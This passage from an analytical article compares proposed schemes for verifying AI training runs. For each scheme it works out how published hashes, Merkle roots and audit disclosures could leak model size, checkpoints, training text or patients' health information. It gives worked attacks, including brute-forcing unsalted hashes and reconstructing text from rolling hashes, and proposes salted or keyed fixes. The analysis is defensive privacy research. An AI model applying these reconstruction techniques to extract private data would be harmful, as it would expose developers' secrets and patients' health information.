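The random seeds may also reveal the order of the data. If the developer's software uses them to shuffle the training set, the regulator can work out which item the model was trained on at each step, even for transitions the regulator didn't pick.

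The regulator also receives the weights at the start and end of every transition it checks. Berghoff bases the storage estimates on a model with about 134 million parameters, which takes half a gigabyte per checkpoint. Opening 50 of 2,500 transitions would give the regulator up to 100 checkpoints, and the latest would on average come from the last 2% of the run. A nearly finished model is probably worth more to a competitor than anything in a proof path.

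The developer could keep the list of hashes private without changing the design much. Berghoff's appendix already proposes a separate subtree for it, so the developer could open only the entries for the items in the selected transitions and salt the rest. The regulator would then no longer be able to search the training set for a file it knows to be poisoned. The weights are harder to protect, since the regulator can't repeat the training without them.

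### Roots for every layer and step

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the records and proof paths inside zero-knowledge proofs, so the developer doesn't have to hand over weights. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the initial weights and the training specification. The specification is a machine-readable description of one training step that covers everything from layer sizes to random seeds. At every step, the developer publishes the roots of six tensors (arrays of numbers) for each layer: the layer's input and output, and four intermediate results from its attention mechanism.

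When the regulator picks a step, the developer reruns it and proves that the results match the roots. The regulator learns that the proof passed but never sees a weight, a gradient or a training document.

The number of roots reveals the number of layers, as the researchers concede, because the developer publishes six roots per layer at each training step. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so its developer would publish 756 roots per step, and anyone watching the ledger could divide by six to get the layer count. Over 1.15 million steps, the developer would publish about 870 million roots, or 28 gigabytes.

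The researchers' appendix lists the length of the run as public information, along with the training schedule, the sizes of the proofs and the positions that the regulator sampled. Nobody would have to count the steps to learn how long the run was.

The appendix also contains a version that would hide the number of layers, because the developer publishes only one combined commitment and one network hash per step. But the sampled positions may still reveal it. If the regulator checks one random layer of a 126-layer network in each of 1,000 steps, the chance of never checking the last layer is about 1 in 2,900, so the highest layer number in the sample is almost certainly the number of layers.

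The sampled positions would also reveal the model's approximate width, if they are ordinary row and column numbers. The researchers propose sampling 4,605 entries from each tensor they check. In a tensor with 16,384 columns, the highest column number sampled would typically be only three or four below the true width, and repeated audits would close the gap. The parameter count of a standard language model can be estimated as 12 times the number of layers times the width squared. With 126 layers, this gives 12 × 126 × 16,384² = 406 billion, almost exactly the true figure. The developer could prevent this by choosing the positions inside the proof, from the regulator's random seed, without publishing them.

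### Which of the published roots can a reader guess?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch a privacy proof that relies on hiding commitments, but their formulas for the dataset, weights and specification use unsalted hashes and Merkle roots. Most of the roots are still safe because they cover activations (the numbers that pass between a model's layers), which outsiders can't compute without the weights.

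This would change if a developer released a checkpoint from the middle of a run. The input to the first layer depends only on the text and the model's table of token values, which is part of the checkpoint. In the researchers' cost estimates, each tensor covers a sequence of 2,048 tokens. A publisher with the checkpoint could therefore run an article of that length through the table and look for a matching root among those from the next step, though it would have to guess exactly where the sequence started. The publisher could also test deeper layers, because the design forces the chips to give identical results every time so that the regulator can check a step.

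A competitor could try to guess the training specification from its hash even without a checkpoint. If the competitor has narrowed everything except a 32-bit random seed down to a million possibilities, 4.3 × 10^15 candidates remain. The seeds come last in the proposed format, so the competitor needs to hash everything before them only once per possibility. If the developer uses SHA-256, the gaming card from the earlier examples could finish the search in about two days. A 128-bit random seed would make the search infeasible, because it would work like a salt.

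The developer may also commit in advance to limits on the run, such as the maximum number of operations and steps, the type of training and the data filter. If it publishes these limits, competitors learn roughly how large a run it is planning, although it can set them looser than the run needs. The researchers also let it publish only a hash of the limits and reveal them on request. That hash would be the easiest of all to reverse by guessing. If the limits are round numbers with a billion plausible combinations, the gaming card can try them all in less than a second.

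The developer can close these gaps with little extra computation. Because the proof paths stay inside the zero-knowledge proof, it doesn't have to salt every leaf. It can hash each root with one secret salt, publish the result and include this step in the proof. With Poseidon, the step adds about 75 constraints, while the researchers expect even a small check to take up to 20 billion constraints.

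### The device on the network cable

A developer could invent consistent records for a run that never happened, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add an independent source of evidence. In the stronger version of their design, the regulator installs a device that captures and hashes the traffic between the developer's machines.

Large training runs often split the weights across many machines, which exchange them during every step. A device that stored this traffic could collect most or all of the model, so the developer has to trust that the device keeps only hashes.

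The main text describes plain SHA-256 trees over the traffic. In the appendix, the device uses a secret key so that a regulator who knows what traffic to expect can't confirm a guess. This protection works only if the regulator, which owns the device, never learns the key. The researchers leave the problem of a compromised device open.

They estimate that the entire design would add 2–10% to the cost of a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of this comes from making the chips give identical results, which slowed training by 1.6–8.2% in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips. They assume hashing adds 0.5–1.5%, but the program they describe currently adds 1.6–3.3%, which would bring the total to about 3–12%.

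Nobody has built the full system. The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. They also say that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full training step of a large language model in the arithmetic that chips use.

### A public recipe on a blockchain

*OVIG* is for clients who pay another company to fine-tune an open model. The client publishes nearly everything before training starts. The blockchain holds the number of steps, the batch size, the learning-rate schedule, the random seeds, and the roots of the initial model and dataset. The model and dataset are also public. The tree size reveals nothing new because anyone can calculate it from the published number of steps and the interval between saved states.

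The main secret is the trained model, and every audit discloses it. The training company saves the model's state at regular intervals, and a committee reruns the training for a random selection of those intervals. In one setup, the company saves a state every 2,000 steps of a million-step run, and five committee members each check 25 of the 500 intervals, so each member receives about a tenth of the saved states. The committee must also confirm that the last state in the tree matches the model the client received. The original model is public, so each member can put together a complete copy of the fine-tuned one.

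Salting the leaves would protect the states that the committee doesn't open, but it would help little because anyone with the hardware can follow the public recipe and train a nearly identical model. *OVIG* leaves privacy during audits for future work. Its design suits public research better than a company's private fine-tuning. In this setup, the design adds 14.3% to the computation.

### Reports about individual people

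*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* describes FG-Trac, a system that logs what happens to each person's data so that they can check how a model used it. Its designers argue that putting only the Merkle root on a blockchain preserves privacy, because the raw logs stay off the blockchain.

This is true for someone who sees only the root, but less true for someone who receives a report from the logs.

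FG-Trac replaces each person's identifier with its SHA-256 hash, without a salt or key. If a clinic numbers its patients with seven digits, a gaming graphics card can hash every possible number almost instantly. A person's hash also stays the same in every report, so readers can link reports without reversing it. To illustrate one result, the designers themselves found the original pictures by comparing hashed identifiers with a public image collection.

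They also tested FG-Trac on brain scans from 582 people in a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). One participant's report contained:

- whether the model used the scan for training, validation or testing, with the times of the logged events and the last epoch that used it
- how much attention the model paid to the scan and to personal details such as age (53% and 47%)
- an influence score, which estimates how much the participant's data helped or hindered the model's predictions about other people.

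The influence score raises the most serious privacy problem. The participant had a positive influence on 22 other people and a negative influence on 36. These 58 people are a tenth of the study, the same size as one test group in the designers' experiment, so the scores probably cover everyone in that group. The report lists the hashed identifiers of the people who benefited most, and the designers note that these people shared the participant's diagnosis.

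A participant who knows their own diagnosis can therefore infer other people's likely diagnoses. If the participant can also guess those people's identifiers, the report discloses health information about named individuals. FG-Trac releases reports only to authorised users, but here the authorised user learns health information about people who never agreed to share it.

The proof paths may reveal more. One FG-Trac log records each person's hashed identifier and whether their data went into training, validation or testing. If a neighbouring leaf holds only such an entry, a reader who knows the 582 identifiers has just 1,746 candidates to try, three for each identifier. The designers encrypt the stored logs but don't specify whether the leaves are hashes of the encrypted or the readable entries. Hashing the encrypted entries would prevent this guessing, much as salts do, if the encryption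 is properly randomised.

A keyed hash would protect the identifiers from guessing. To stop one participant from learning about another, the developer would have to leave the other people out of the report. If the developer hashed each field with its own salt, it could prove the 58 influence scores without showing whom they concern.

### Letting outsiders search the training data

Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, is meant to let outsiders test whether a model was trained on a particular text. Its hash chain contains fingerprints of the data and the optimiser's state as well as the weights. The developer publishes the chain as a certificate with one set of records for each training step, so the certificate reveals how many steps the run took.

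The proposed designs are meant to keep the training technique private. The developer can also keep undeclared data private, apart from the fact that it used some. How well the designs protect privacy depends on the two kinds of data fingerprint, an ordinary cryptographic hash and a Karp-style rolling hash. The rolling hash lets outsiders check any fragment of the text.

A rolling hash summarises a short window of text, updating the result each time the window moves by one token. This lets a publisher recognise a paragraph even if the developer cleaned up the rest of the page differently, which isn't possible with one hash per document.

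In the standard form of such a hash, the token at position r is a number d(r), the window contains L tokens, and a and p are fixed numbers. The hash of the window that starts at r is

F(r) = a^(L−1) × d(r) + a^(L−2) × d(r+1) + ... + d(r+L−1) mod p,

where "mod p" means that only the remainder after dividing by p counts. Multiplying F(r) by a and subtracting it from the next window's hash cancels every token that the two windows share:

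F(r+1) − a × F(r) = d(r+L) − a^L × d(r) mod p.

Only two unknowns remain, the token that left the window and the one that entered it.

For example, suppose a = 10, the window is three tokens long, the tokens are 4, 7, 2 and 9, and p is too large to affect the result. The two hashes are then 472 and 729. Subtracting 10 times the first hash from the second gives 729 − 4,720 = −3,991, which must equal the token entering the window minus 1,000 times the token leaving it. If tokens are single digits, the entering token must be 9 and the leaving token must be 4.

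Real vocabularies are larger, but the same calculation works. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens gives 40 billion pairs of old and new tokens. If p is about 2^61, the chance that any wrong pair also fits is about 1 in 58 million. An outsider only has to try the 200,000 values for the old token, since each one determines the new token. If p is about 2^31, roughly 19 wrong pairs fit, but the outsider can rule out nearly all of them by checking the new token against the equation for the position where it leaves the window.

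Repeating this for every position recovers the entire text if the text is at least two windows long. This works only if the outsider knows a and p, p is much larger than the vocabulary, and the developer publishes the hash of every window in order.

This is an inference from the standard formula, not a test of Liu and Sharma's software. If these conditions hold in a real certificate, the certificate discloses the training data itself, including any undeclared data whose hashes it contains. In one of the two settings that Liu and Sharma consider, the developer already publishes its data, so this would do no harm. In the other, the developer releases only the model's weights, and the leak would matter a great deal.

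Keeping a secret would stop the calculation, but outsiders could no longer check texts on their own. Passing each window's hash through SHA-256 before publishing it would also prevent the subtraction, but someone who already has one window of a document could still extend it. The next window contains only one new token, so 200,000 guesses are enough to find it, and the same search then works on the window after that. At the gaming card's SHA-256 rate, recovering a 100,000-token novel from its opening lines would take about a second.

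Releasing only the hashes of non-overlapping windows would be safer. A publisher could still search for a passage by hashing the window at every position in its own copy, because any passage almost twice as long as the window contains at least one complete window whose hash was released. Someone without the text would have to guess an entire window, which is infeasible if the text is unpredictable and the window has a few dozen tokens.

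### Keeping the records on site

Shavit's plan avoids many of these disclosures because the records stay in the trusted cluster and only the verdict leaves it. This protects checkpoints without a zero-knowledge proof, but the developer and regulator have to agree on the hardware and the program.

The hashes outside the cluster still need protection, including the hash of the starting weights. Shavit wants developers to generate those weights from a short seed. If the seed is a popular choice such as 42 and the developer doesn't salt the hash, a reader can generate the starting weights for each plausible architecture, hash them, and see which hash matches. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, so each guess is slow, but a reader who has narrowed the choice to a few dozen architectures could test them all.

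### The designs compared

The table leaves out Shavit's plan because it can work with several kinds of commitment.

| Design | What the developer commits to | Who sees the commitments | What a check discloses | Salt or secret key | Public counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berghoff | Settings, hashes of all training items, checkpoints | The regulator | All settings and item hashes; weights and data for the selected transitions | None | None, but the regulator gets the number of steps, checkpoints and training items |
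| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Specification, dataset, weights, six tensors per layer at every step | Everyone | Whether the proof passed | None for the roots; a key for network traffic in the appendix | Steps, and layers in the main version |
| *OVIG* | Initial model, dataset, saved states, final model | Everyone | The selected states and the final model | None | Steps and saved states |
| FG-Trac | Log entries about each person or sample | Everyone sees the root | One person's history and other people's hashed identifiers | None for identifiers; unclear for leaves | None |
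| Liu and Sharma | Data, weights and optimiser state at every step | Everyone | Whether a text was in the training data; possibly the data itself | None that would stop outsiders from testing a text | Steps |
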